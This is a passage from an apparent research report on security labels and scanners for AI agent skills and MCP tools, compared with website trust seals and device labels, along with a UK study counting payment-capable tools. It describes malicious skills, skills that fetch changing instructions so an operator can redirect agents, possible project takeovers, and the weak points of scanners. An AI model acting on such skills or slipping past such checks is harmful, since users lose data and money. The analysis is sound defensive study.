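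The true share of malicious skills could be higher than 0.52%. The researchers counted a case as suspicious only if the project itself looked suspicious, so they would have missed a malicious skill in an ordinary-looking project. The study also left out ClawHub, whose skills had no project to compare them with. It used its own flags rather than the verdicts that skills.sh shows.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used the looser meaning. Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, read 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, whether or not the skill seemed malicious. They did not flag a skill solely for the powers it requested. The table compares their decisions with those of the three scanners ClawHub was using.

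| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% |

By this standard, most flags were right, but 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed review. These rates may not hold for the whole marketplace, because Xiong and Zhang could only use 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March. The reviewers also had to judge how serious a concern must be to justify review, and reviewers who required more serious concerns would have counted more flags as false alarms.

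The warnings therefore seem more reliable as advice to look closer than as accusations, though they are often worded like accusations. In skills.sh's *vercel-automation* (2026), Socket's audit has the headings "Fail" and "Malware" and a severity of "High". The explanation reports no "obvious malware indicators" and describes a skill that does what it claims but can make major changes to a user's websites. Someone who reads only the headings would think Socket had found malware.

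Even ClawHub's "malicious" verdict covers more than attacks on the user. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that got this verdict for openly promoting ways to bypass websites' bot defenses. ClawHub has good reason not to distribute such a skill, but it may harm others rather than the person who installs it.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

A scanner can do well in a test and still give users warnings that are almost always wrong. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Of the scanners that marketplaces use, Cisco's skill-scanner with the Qwen3.6 model did best, missing 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagging 17.8% of the harmless ones. A smaller marketplace, skillmd.com, uses it, but ClawHub and skills.sh do not.

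More than half of the skills in the test were malicious, but in a marketplace they are rare. An earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 160 in 100,000. In a marketplace with 100,000 skills and that share of malicious ones, Cisco's scanner would produce these results:

1. It flags 95.1% of the 160 malicious skills, which is about 152, and misses the other 8.
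2. It flags 17.8% of the 99,840 harmless skills, which is about 17,800.
3. Users see nearly 18,000 warnings, of which 152 are right. That is 0.8%, or about one in 118.

The next table repeats the calculation for other scanners in the study. SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, both used GPT-5.4, which gave each its best overall score. ClawHub's own rules use no language model. No marketplace uses skill-vetter, which had the best overall score in the study.

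| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Correct warnings per 100,000 skills | False warnings per 100,000 skills | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% | 152 | 17,800 | 0.8% |
| SkillSpector | 5.8% | 22.2% | 151 | 22,200 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13.9% | 8.5% | 138 | 8,500 | 1.6% |
| skill-vetter | 7.0% | 6.3% | 149 | 6,300 | 2.3% |
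| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% | 12 | 0 | 100% |

ClawHub's own rules never flagged a harmless skill in the test, but they caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Using rules that avoid false alarms to block downloads makes sense, since a mistaken block could harm an honest developer. But these rules are no use for reassuring people that the skills that pass are safe.

The share of correct warnings depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, which would reduce that share to about 0.5%. If one in eight skills were malicious, as Koi found in early February, about 42% of the warnings from Cisco's scanner would be correct. Removing malicious skills from a marketplace therefore makes the remaining warnings less likely to be correct, even if the scanner stays the same.

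The calculation also assumes that scanners make mistakes as often in a marketplace as in the test. This seems roughly true for Cisco's scanner. Holzbauer and colleagues found that it flagged 16.7% of the skills on ClawHub and 14.0% of those on skills.sh. If malicious skills are as rare as the later counts suggest, nearly all of the flagged skills must have been harmless.

Another scanner had a much lower false-alarm rate in marketplaces than in testing. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a system that flagged 5% of harmless skills in a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless ones. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms when the researchers ran it on 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. It flagged only 620, and a manual review found that 400 of them were malicious. Almost two-thirds of its warnings were right, so a low share of correct warnings isn't inevitable.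 The researchers couldn't tell how many malicious skills it missed.

Finally, the calculation treats every skill as either malicious or harmless. Yang and colleagues left out risky skills that showed no sign of bad intent, such as those with serious security flaws. A warning about one of these could help a user, but it would be misleading if it suggested that the developer was an attacker.

SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, or 45,800 of every 100,000. If 160 of every 100,000 skills were malicious, then even if SkillSpector flagged all of them, they would make up only 0.35% of the skills it recommends against installing.

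Snyk reports much better results for skills.sh. It says its most serious category of warning caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular legitimate ones. Nobody has confirmed this independently, and Yang and colleagues couldn't test any of the three skills.sh scanners because the scanners' code isn't public. Zero false alarms in 100 skills is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 3,000 false warnings in a marketplace of 100,000 skills. The rate could be higher for less popular skills, which may be harder to recognize as harmless.

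Many false alarms seem avoidable. Yang and colleagues traced 36% of the findings behind these false alarms to skills that handled passwords, access keys or local settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it, which is how the skill logs in. skills.sh's *vercel* (2026) similarly shows a "Fail" from Snyk over access keys with names like "test token", which look like placeholders.

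Yang and colleagues gave skill-vetter better instructions for telling attacks from ordinary behavior. With GPT-5.4, it then wrongly flagged 9 of 150 harmless skills, down from about 66, and missed about 6 of 150 malicious ones, down from 11. The new instructions helped in eight of nine combinations of models and test sets.

### Verdicts that go out of date

A verdict applies to the version of a skill that the scanner checked, and the skill can change afterwards. The risk of an outdated verdict is greater on skills.sh, which lists skills but downloads them directly from GitHub. If a developer edits a skill after the scan, users may get a version that no scanner has checked. ClawHub stores its own copy of each skill, so the files that users download can match the ones it scanned.

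ClawHub rescans its stored copies of skills every day, but those scans would not detect changes to instructions that a skill fetches each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, worked this way. Its operator could change what every user's agent did without publishing a new version.

This has already happened in a skill that recommended banks and investment services. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the skill fetched its product list from the developer's website, so the developer could change the recommendations at any time. The list's links earned the developer a commission. The skill was one of five malicious skills that Unit 42 found still available on ClawHub between February and May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

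A skill's owner can also change. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 121 skills on skills.sh and another marketplace linked to seven abandoned projects that someone else could have taken over. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and notified the marketplaces.

A user can tell from an audit's date how old the verdict is, but not whether the skill has changed since. For example, skills.sh's *skill-installer* (2026) shows a "Pass" from Gen dated February 17. It would be safer for the installation program to compare the skill's files with those the scanner checked and request a new scan if they differ. ClawHub already computes a digital fingerprint of each skill's files, which would make this comparison easy. A marketplace could refuse to list skills that fetch instructions as they run, or state on their labels that the verdict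 doesn't cover those instructions.

The verdict on an unchanged skill can also change. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in Holzbauer and colleagues' data from March, but 8.0% in Koc and colleagues' data from May. Neither study explains the difference. New skills, changes to the scanner and different ways of counting could all have contributed.

### Whether a flag changes downloads

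No study appears to have measured whether a flag on ClawHub or skills.sh makes people less likely to install a skill. The studies above tested only whether the verdicts are accurate. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when their agent asked, so marketplace users may ignore flags too.

On skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found flags on 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installations, compared with 19.3% of all skills. Flags may have put some people off, but this comparison can't establish that. Popular skills may simply be safer, and many of the installations may have happened before the audits began.

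Public data would allow a better test. Hu and colleagues released a dataset with each skill's usage figures, dates and scan results up to March 18. Xiong and Zhang collected downloads and scanner results for the whole marketplace in June and have partial records from March. With a few more snapshots, researchers could find skills that went from clean to suspicious and compare the change in their downloads with the change for similar skills that stayed clean. Bian and colleagues used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study privacy labels.

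The main difficulty is that a skill may be flagged because it changed, and the change itself could put users off. Researchers should therefore study skills whose verdict changed while their files stayed the same. The scanners' instability would help, because when a language model flags an unchanged skill that it passed the day before, who sees the warning is decided by chance, almost as in a randomized trial. Researchers would need daily records of the label on each page, because snapshots taken weeks apart would miss most of these changes.

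They would also have to leave out skills with a "malicious" verdict. ClawHub blocks downloads of these skills, so a drop in downloads would show only that the block works. On skills.sh, these skills disappear from search results, which would reduce installations even if nobody read the warning.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people chose a skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that developers can inflate them. One skill for installing other skills, whose ClawHub page carried the banner "Skill flagged — suspicious patterns detected", had about 3,200 downloads but only 37 recorded installations. The installation figures may be too low. Xiong and Zhang excluded them from their analysis because of undercounting. A study of the labels' effect would have to check that downloads and installations moved in the same direction.

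The same page offers a prompt that users can paste into OpenClaw to have the agent install the skill. Users who copy it have had a chance to see the banner. When an agent finds and installs a skill without the user visiting the page, the warning can work only if the agent reads it or the installer enforces it. A study of downloads should count these installations separately because they show how software, rather than people, responds to a flag.

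## Website trust seals and security labels for connected devices

Automated scanners can recheck a whole marketplace every day, but users can't rely on many of their verdicts. In certification, which is slower, a company or public body checks a product against written requirements, and the product's maker then displays a mark. Websites have used privacy seals of this kind since the 1990s, and governments have more recently created security labels for connected devices, such as home cameras and routers. The seals and labels differ in who assigns them, who pays for them and how much anyone checks.

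### Certified sites that deserved less trust

The best-known privacy seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own accounts of what they did with users' data. Sites displayed the seal where people registered or paid. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

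Edelman matched the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine, with SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, used software that entered a different email address in each web form it found, then counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

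| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The absolute difference was small, about 29 more untrustworthy sites per 1,000, and nearly 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy. But a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A user who knew this would have been slightly more careful on seeing the seal.

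Certified sites tend to be complex, which gives them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email forms. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in criteria. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and data use but didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what it could bundle with its software. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share users' email addresses, and giving it one address led to 485 emails a week. Edelman argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever the rules said. Agent users could make the same mistake with a "verified" badge that confirms only who published a tool.

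TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure shows that TRUSTe turned away the untrustworthy sites. Its enforcement after certification was also light. Edelman found that TRUSTe had revoked two certifications in ten years and that none of the 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 had led it to require a change.

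### How weak checks attract the wrong applicants

Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, which occurs when the people keenest to make a deal are the ones the other side has most reason to avoid. Bad drivers, for instance, may want more car insurance than good drivers do. With invented numbers, it could work like this for a seal that costs $5,000 a year:

1. The issuer barely checks applicants, so a dishonest shop can get the seal as easily as an honest one.
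2. A well-known, honest shop already has its customers' trust. The seal would add only $3,000 to its profits, so it doesn't apply.
3. An unknown shop that sells its customers' addresses has more to gain from looking respectable. The seal would add $20,000, so it applies.
4. Dishonest shops make up a growing share of the seal's holders, and the seal becomes a worse guide for users.
5. The issuer could reject these shops, but it would lose their fees. As Edelman (2006) pointed out, certifiers that charge for each certificate earn nothing from a rejection.

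Strict checks would break the chain at the first step, because the dishonest shop would have to stop selling addresses to qualify.

Users should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, but they may learn slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and later applicants could benefit from the good name those companies had given the seal. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings. A year later, 2.2% of 319 members were untrustworthy, and in January 2006, 3.4% of 1,554 were. The 2006 figure is below 5.4%, probably because it includes members outside the sample of popular sites. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behavior, so the trend is only suggestive.

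Some indirect evidence suggests that seals changed what people did. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison sites in which shops with seals could charge more without losing customers. Hundreds of sites also kept paying to renew their seals, and they could have tested the effect by showing the seal to a random half of visitors. If seals did attract customers, some of those customers went to untrustworthy sites.

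BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so charging the labeled companies doesn't have to ruin a scheme. It checked applicants more carefully than TRUSTe did, requiring membership in a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members looked safer than average, but only three of them were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. The careful checks kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, reported issuing only 631 privacy seals and later closed the program to new applicants.

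### Singapore's four levels

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for connected devices in October 2020. The label shows one to four asterisks, and the government's Cyber Security Agency makes the final decision on each application. The table combines the requirements in the agency's *CLS(IoT) Scheme Specifications* (2025) with the fees, in Singapore dollars, from its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025).

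| Level | What it adds | How a laboratory checks it | Application fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default passwords, a way to report flaws, software updates | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | $57 |
| 2 | All mandatory rules of a European security standard | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | $142 |
| 3 | Secure design and maintenance, no known exploitable flaws in the software | Also scans the software, in about 3 to 5 working days | $633 |
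| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | Also tries to break into the device, in up to 15 working days | $2,347 |

Levels 1 and 2 rely on the maker's declarations, as app privacy labels do, but the maker must also submit evidence, such as screenshots and descriptions of its procedures. Since April 2025, an approved laboratory has had to review this evidence before the agency does. Nobody tests the device itself at these levels.

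According to the scheme's specifications, laboratories should expect multiple false alarms from the software scan at Level 3. The laboratory has to examine each finding with the maker, justify any it dismisses and rescan the software after repairs. Buyers see only the final level, whereas users of the skill marketplaces ClawHub and skills.sh receive many of the false alarms and have to sort them out themselves.

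Manufacturers hire the laboratories, so the laboratories have some of the same incentive as TRUSTe to please their customers. The agency limits this problem by approving the laboratories, reviewing their reports and asking for more testing if the work is inadequate. It can also have a label corrected or removed if the device turns out not to meet the requirements.

The levels combine how secure a device has to be with how thoroughly someone has checked it. A well-built camera whose maker paid only for Level 1 will look worse than an equally secure camera at Level 4. Even the top level gives little assurance against a skilled attacker, since the test covers what a "basic attacker" could do. A directory of agent tools could avoid some of this confusion by showing what a tool can do separately from who has tested it.

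Singapore has also reduced duplicate testing by accepting certain device security labels from Finland, Germany and South Korea for a fee of $51. Plugin directories could make similar agreements, so that a developer who lists the same connector in three directories goes through only one review.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US government announced its own device label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023, but no product carries it yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) owns the program. The mark is pass/fail, and a QR code beside it will link to a registry with details such as how long the maker will provide security updates. Under the FCC's (2024) rules, an accredited laboratory tests the product, and the manufacturer then applies to a private "label administrator" for permission to use the mark.

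Much of the delay came from choosing those administrators. The FCC paused the program in June 2025 over the ties to China of its lead administrator, UL Solutions (Neenan, 2026), and the company stepped down in December. In April 2026, the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, a nonprofit certification body, as the replacement, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). The program has no federal funding, so the administrators must share the lead administrator's costs. In August, the FCC conditionally approved two more administrators. Conditional approval does not allow a company to authorize the label, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026).

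On October 27, the FCC asked for comments on the label's design, renewals and enforcement. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports a goal of labeling products in 2027. The security requirements and test methods are still unsettled.

Wiley also warns manufacturers about liability, because the FCC declined to give companies in the program a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection if a labeled product is hacked. A company that displays the mark makes a claim about its security, and a customer could use that claim against the company in court. This risk gives manufacturers a reason to be honest, but also a reason to stay out of the program, which is voluntary. OpenAI's Elevated Risk label has the opposite legal effect, because OpenAI promises less for features that carry it.

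### What buyers say and what they pay

In a Singapore survey presented at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, 82% of consumers said they considered cybersecurity labels when buying a smart device. This is weak evidence about sales, because a label can be one consideration among many.

Researchers have also tested device labels online. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) summarizes a survey that asked 1,371 people how facts about a device's privacy and security affected their sense of risk and willingness to buy it. It also describes a study of 180 people that tested five facts, including how a device controls access, one at a time and together on a label. Participants were willing to pay a substantial premium for devices with better security and privacy.

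What people pay is better evidence than what they say they would pay, but even choices involving real payment can exaggerate a label's effect, as the French food labels showed. Online studies of device labels probably overstate the effect in shops too, because they direct attention to the label. *Security Update Labels* (2019) cites a supporting experiment, which suggests that shoppers will pay more for privacy when the information is prominent and easy to understand.

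Concern about security also varies by product. According to *Security Update Labels*, people in one survey considered security and privacy important when buying a home camera or smart thermostat, but not a smart toothbrush. If tool users think the same way, they might read a label on an email connector and ignore one on a weather connector. Ignoring the second label would be reasonable if the weather connector handled only weather data, but not if it could also read their email.

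Designers also have to decide how much to put on the label. For *Ask the Experts* (2020), researchers consulted 22 privacy and security experts over three rounds and interviewed 15 people who owned connected devices, then designed a prototype label. They gave it layers because the experts had identified far more relevant facts than would fit on a package. The Cyber Trust Mark also adds a layer, through a QR code, but many buyers may never scan it.

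The closest evidence on AI products comes from *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 21 American users of generative AI. Information about security and privacy rarely determined which tools they adopted. Popularity was the main factor for 14 of them, ten of whom took it as a sign that a tool was safer. In app stores, however, popularity didn't predict whether an app's privacy label was accurate.

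Many participants found the available information incomplete or hard to believe, and they wanted independent evaluations. The sample was small, and people don't always use the information they ask for. Still, a label from an outside evaluator might convince some users who don't believe a company's claims about its own product.

### Who should assign the label

The table compares four parties that could assign the labels. The entries for public testing are partly extrapolated, because manufacturers pay for much of the testing in Singapore and the United States.

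| Assigner | Cost | Speed | Incentive | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Almost nothing | Immediate | Gains from a mild label | Risks a claim if the label is false |
| Platform | Platform pays | Fast for scans, slower for human review | Wants safe tools, but also wants many tools | Can limit its promises in its terms |
| Paid certifier | Developer pays, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe | Depends on how much it checks | Earns fees only from approvals | TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both disclaimed it |
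| Public tester | Taxpayers or developers pay | 3 to 15 working days for Singapore's tests | Doesn't need approvals to make a profit | Depends on national law |

A paid seal with weak checks is the worst of these options for agent tools. The developer of a password-stealing skill could easily afford the fee and would gain more from the badge than an honest developer users already know. Self-declaration has the same incentive problem, but users can see that the developer made the claim.

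SiteAdvisor avoided adverse selection because sites did not have to apply for a rating. It rated hundreds of thousands of sites, good and bad, while TRUSTe certified fewer than 2,000. A platform or public body could test every listed tool in the same way and publish all the results, including failures. Developers who expected a bad grade could then not opt out.

Whoever assigns the label needs a reason to correct mistakes. Edelman proposes making certifiers legally liable for their worst errors, or having regulators publish complaints about certified sites. Liability would encourage better checks but make them more expensive, and certifiers might refuse to cover small developers. Publishing complaints is cheaper and would work for platforms as well as certifiers.

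### Tools that change every week

Device certification relies on products changing slowly. A Singapore label lasts up to three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of stakeholders recommended renewing the mark every five years, but FCC staff prefer three because they worry about outdated protections. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and home security cameras, where a successful attack could do more harm.

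If a connector changed every week, it would go through about 156 versions in three years. Testing each version wouldn't work either. A scan like the one at Level 3 takes up to a working week, so the result would arrive just as the next version came out, and a Level 4 test could finish after three more versions had come out. The developer would also pay about $33,000 a year in Singapore's Level 3 fees alone.

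Only the developer's declaration and automated scans are fast enough to cover every weekly version, and both are often wrong. Slower checks are useful for things that change less often, such as who publishes a tool, how the publisher handles reports of flaws and whether it reviews its own code before release. Singapore's labelling scheme already examines some of these practices at Level 3. Slower checks wouldn't protect users from a publisher who later turned dishonest or sold the tool, so a change of owner should trigger a new review.

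A change in what the tool can do should also trigger a new review. Suppose a certified email connector can only search messages. An update that fixes a spelling mistake could go out after an automated scan, and the connector would stay certified. If an update added a tool for sending email, the platform could hold it back until a person had tested it, while users kept the search-only version. The platform would have to detect the new ability from the connector's list of tools and its behavior, because a dishonest developer wouldn't declare it.

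## The UK study of 177,000 agent tools

Risk labels could help regulators even if no user reads them. If every tool that can transfer money carried the same accurate label, a regulator could count these tools, track how fast they spread and decide which to investigate. The four MCP hints can't serve this purpose, because a payment tool and a tool that sends calendar invitations could correctly have the same hints. Both add something to an outside system without deleting anything. Governments that want such a count have to label the tools themselves. Stein tried this on 177,436 public tools in a study for the UK AI Security Institute.

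### How Stein collected and labeled the tools

MCP servers are scattered across the internet, so Stein collected them from several sources. On GitHub, Stein looked for projects with at least one star from another user and the words "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or introductory file. Stein added servers from Smithery, a large MCP directory, and from two well-known lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to read the introductory files, discard anything that wasn't a server and extract each tool's name and description. After this filtering and the removal of duplicates, 19,388 servers remained.

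The model also matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in a US government database. That list is too long for a model to process at once, so the model first chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within that field, then a single task. Human checkers agreed with its choice of field 78% of the time. The narrower choices were less reliable, and Stein mainly uses the broad fields.

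Nobody ran the tools, so the labels are only as accurate as the developers' descriptions. Shi and colleagues found that such descriptions don't always match the code.

### Downloads as a stand-in for use

Outsiders can't see how often agents call a tool, so Stein used monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software. These figures covered 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total.

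Downloads can overstate or understate use. A company that sets up a new virtual computer for every coding task may download the same server hundreds of times, while someone who installs it once and uses it daily adds one download. The data also exclude remote servers and connectors that people add from Claude's directory. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Smithery's usage data, which include remote servers, support this warning. Software and IT tools made up 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads.

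The download figures are also for whole servers, not individual tools. Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If an email server has one tool for searching and three for sending, filing and deleting, each download adds one use of a reading tool and three uses of tools that take actions, even if the user only searches.

Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of the NPM downloads, and another 13 account for 42.9% of the PyPI downloads. If the model mislabeled one of these servers, the totals could shift noticeably.

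### From reading to acting

The table shows the main trends. The first three rows begin in November 2024, when MCP appeared, and the others in January 2025.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use going to tools that act | 27% | 65% |
| The same share for tools from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| Share of downloads going to general-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |
| Public tools | 4,888 | 177,436 |
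| Monthly downloads | 80,000 | 14 million |
| Servers that handle payments | 47 | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% | 62% |

Most of the shift toward action came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Developers still publish more tools that read (51%) than tools that act (36%), but the most popular servers let agents act. Because a few servers dominate downloads, the rise from 27% to 65% is better evidence about those servers than about agent tools in general.

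The share of action tools may have risen more steeply than the study shows. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, on October 1, 2025, for servers that existed by then and on February 1, 2026, for newer ones. If a server started with email search in January 2025 and added sending in June, it counts as able to send email from January. Such cases would inflate the share of action tools in the early months.

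Software and IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service account for 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as managing computer systems. The main exception is finance, which has more action tools for high-stakes occupations than Stein's statistical model predicts. But that model is a weak benchmark, because an occupation's stakes explain only about 3% of the variation in how many tools it has.

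The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold in 13 months, while the number of all public tools grew 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but payment tools seem to have grown with the market rather than faster than it. An authority would still want to know about 1,578 payment servers, almost none of which existed a year earlier. To judge whether agents are moving into finance, it should also track payment servers' share of the total.

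### The trial with financial authorities

Stein's payment count was part of a trial with UK financial authorities, and the project belongs to a wider collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The method works as follows:

1. The language model reads a server's description and writes notes on what the server does and what remains unclear.
2. It describes where the server operates, such as in a particular company's payment service or anywhere on the web.
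3. It lists the information that the server uses to make a payment, such as an amount and a recipient's address.
4. It assigns the server a level from 0 to 4.
5. Analysts count the payment servers for each month and compare the trend with downloads.
6. If a type of tool starts to spread, the authorities can interview companies or ask for usage data.

| Level | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
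| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | Control a computer's mouse and keyboard |
| 1 | Show information | Display bank balances |
| 2 | Request a payment | Create a payment link |
| 3 | Pay through another company | Pay through Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly | Send cryptocurrency |

Six human checkers agreed with the model's payment labels 83% of the time. The levels separate tools that a regulator would treat very differently, because a bank or payment company can stop or reverse some level 3 payments, while a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final. Stein found a trend toward tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency.

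Public tools can give early notice of such changes. An agent wallet for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025. The official version followed in April, and the company's website announced an agent wallet in mid-2025. An unofficial Google Calendar server was on GitHub four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. But Stein picked these examples knowing that the tools had caught on. An authority watching GitHub in January 2025 would have seen thousands of other tools, with no obvious way to tell which would matter.

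Stein presents the method as a first scan and names no regulatory decision that resulted from it. Download counts don't show how much freedom companies give their agents, because they don't identify the companies or their settings. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a survey in October that covered this, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Of the companies that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions and 46% let agents act within set limits, but only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy. The survey runs only every two years, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from a deputy governor of the Bank. Tool counts could help regulators decide when to ask companies sooner.

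### What standardized labels would add

Stein had to infer each label from free text. If developers or platforms labeled tools under shared definitions at publication, authorities in different countries could count the tools in each category and compare the results. This would require every directory to publish its data in the same format and use the same identifier for each tool, so that a connector listed in three directories counts once.

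Standard labels could also speed up the warning. Stein's study relied on data collected on two dates four months apart. A live feed of new and changed labels could alert an authority whenever a tool gained the ability to make payments directly, or when downloads of such a tool passed a threshold. A tool that gained this ability in an update would trigger the alert only if the registry kept a version history.

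Incident reports would also become more useful. NIST argues that a shared vocabulary for tools could help researchers and users report flaws by category. In a hypothetical example, authorities receive confirmed reports of theft involving 40 of the 2,000 tools labeled "pays directly" and 10 of the 20,000 labeled "read-only". Comparing the two rates, 2% and 0.05%, would show whether the label separates dangerous tools from safer ones. Each report would need the tool's identifier and version, and analysts would have to allow for popularity, because heavily used tools produce more reports.

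The most demanding use is a recall. If version 2.3 of an email connector leaks passwords, removing it from a directory protects new users but not those who have already installed it. For a recall to work, someone would have to publish the connector's identifier and the affected versions, and every client would have to check that list before running a tool. The risk label contributes little beyond helping authorities decide which recalls are urgent.

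Xiong and Zhang's study of ClawHub shows how hard it is to track tools without this groundwork. They tracked skills by the marketplace's internal identifier instead of the readable name. Their figures imply that about 2,400 of the 33,399 skills listed in March were gone from the marketplace by June, although people may still have had copies. Two of their data sources, the registry's public history and the text of users' comments, became unavailable during the study. An authority that relies on a platform to share data voluntarily could lose access in the same way.

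User feedback won't supply the missing information, since 77.86% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. A system for linking incidents to tools would need its own reporting channel.

### What a count would miss

Private tools are the largest gap in the study's data. A bank has little reason to publish the tools that connect an agent to its trading system, so the riskiest financial tools may never appear in a public directory. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound. Regulators could require banks to report their internal tools under the same labels. They could also monitor payments. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests using that infrastructure to monitor and control agents. A bank transfer passes through the payment system whether the agent used a public tool, a private one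 or a web browser. Direct cryptocurrency payments can avoid that system, but they are also the payments that Stein's count of public tools captures best.

General-purpose tools are visible, but their labels don't show what people use them for. Stein's instructions to the model give level 0 to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands and controls a computer, because it isn't designed for payments. An agent could still use it to open a bank's website and send money. So as browser and computer tools take a larger share of downloads, a count of payment tools could stay flat while agents make more payments. Stein suggests tracking published skills as well, since a skill for paying suppliers through a browser would show a use that the browser tool's label doesn't.

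Agents may also stop needing published tools. Stein found signs of AI help, such as a coding agent named as co-author, in 62% of the servers created in February 2026. The true share is probably higher. A commercial detector classified much of the introductory text as AI-written in 85 of 197 projects checked, but Stein's method had found signs of AI help in only 24 of those 85. Authorities can still count these servers because they are public, but a tool that an agent writes for one task and then deletes would never appear in a directory. Stein concedes that the method will stop being useful if agents routinely build tools as they need them.

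Wrong labels distort the count, especially for rare tools. Suppose a market has 20,000 servers, of which 1,600 can make payments. If the labels miss 10% of these and wrongly mark 2% of the others, the authority will count 1,440 real payment servers and 368 false ones, for a total of 1,808. This is only 13% too high, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. If just 100 servers could make payments, the same error rates would produce a count of 488, nearly five times the true number.

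An authority has an advantage over a user looking at a single label because it can correct a count for labeling errors. It could check a random sample of servers by hand and find that 90% of payment servers and 2% of other servers get the label. In the first example, it would subtract 2% of all 20,000 servers from the 1,808, leaving 1,408, then divide by 0.88, the difference between the two rates, to get the true figure of 1,600.

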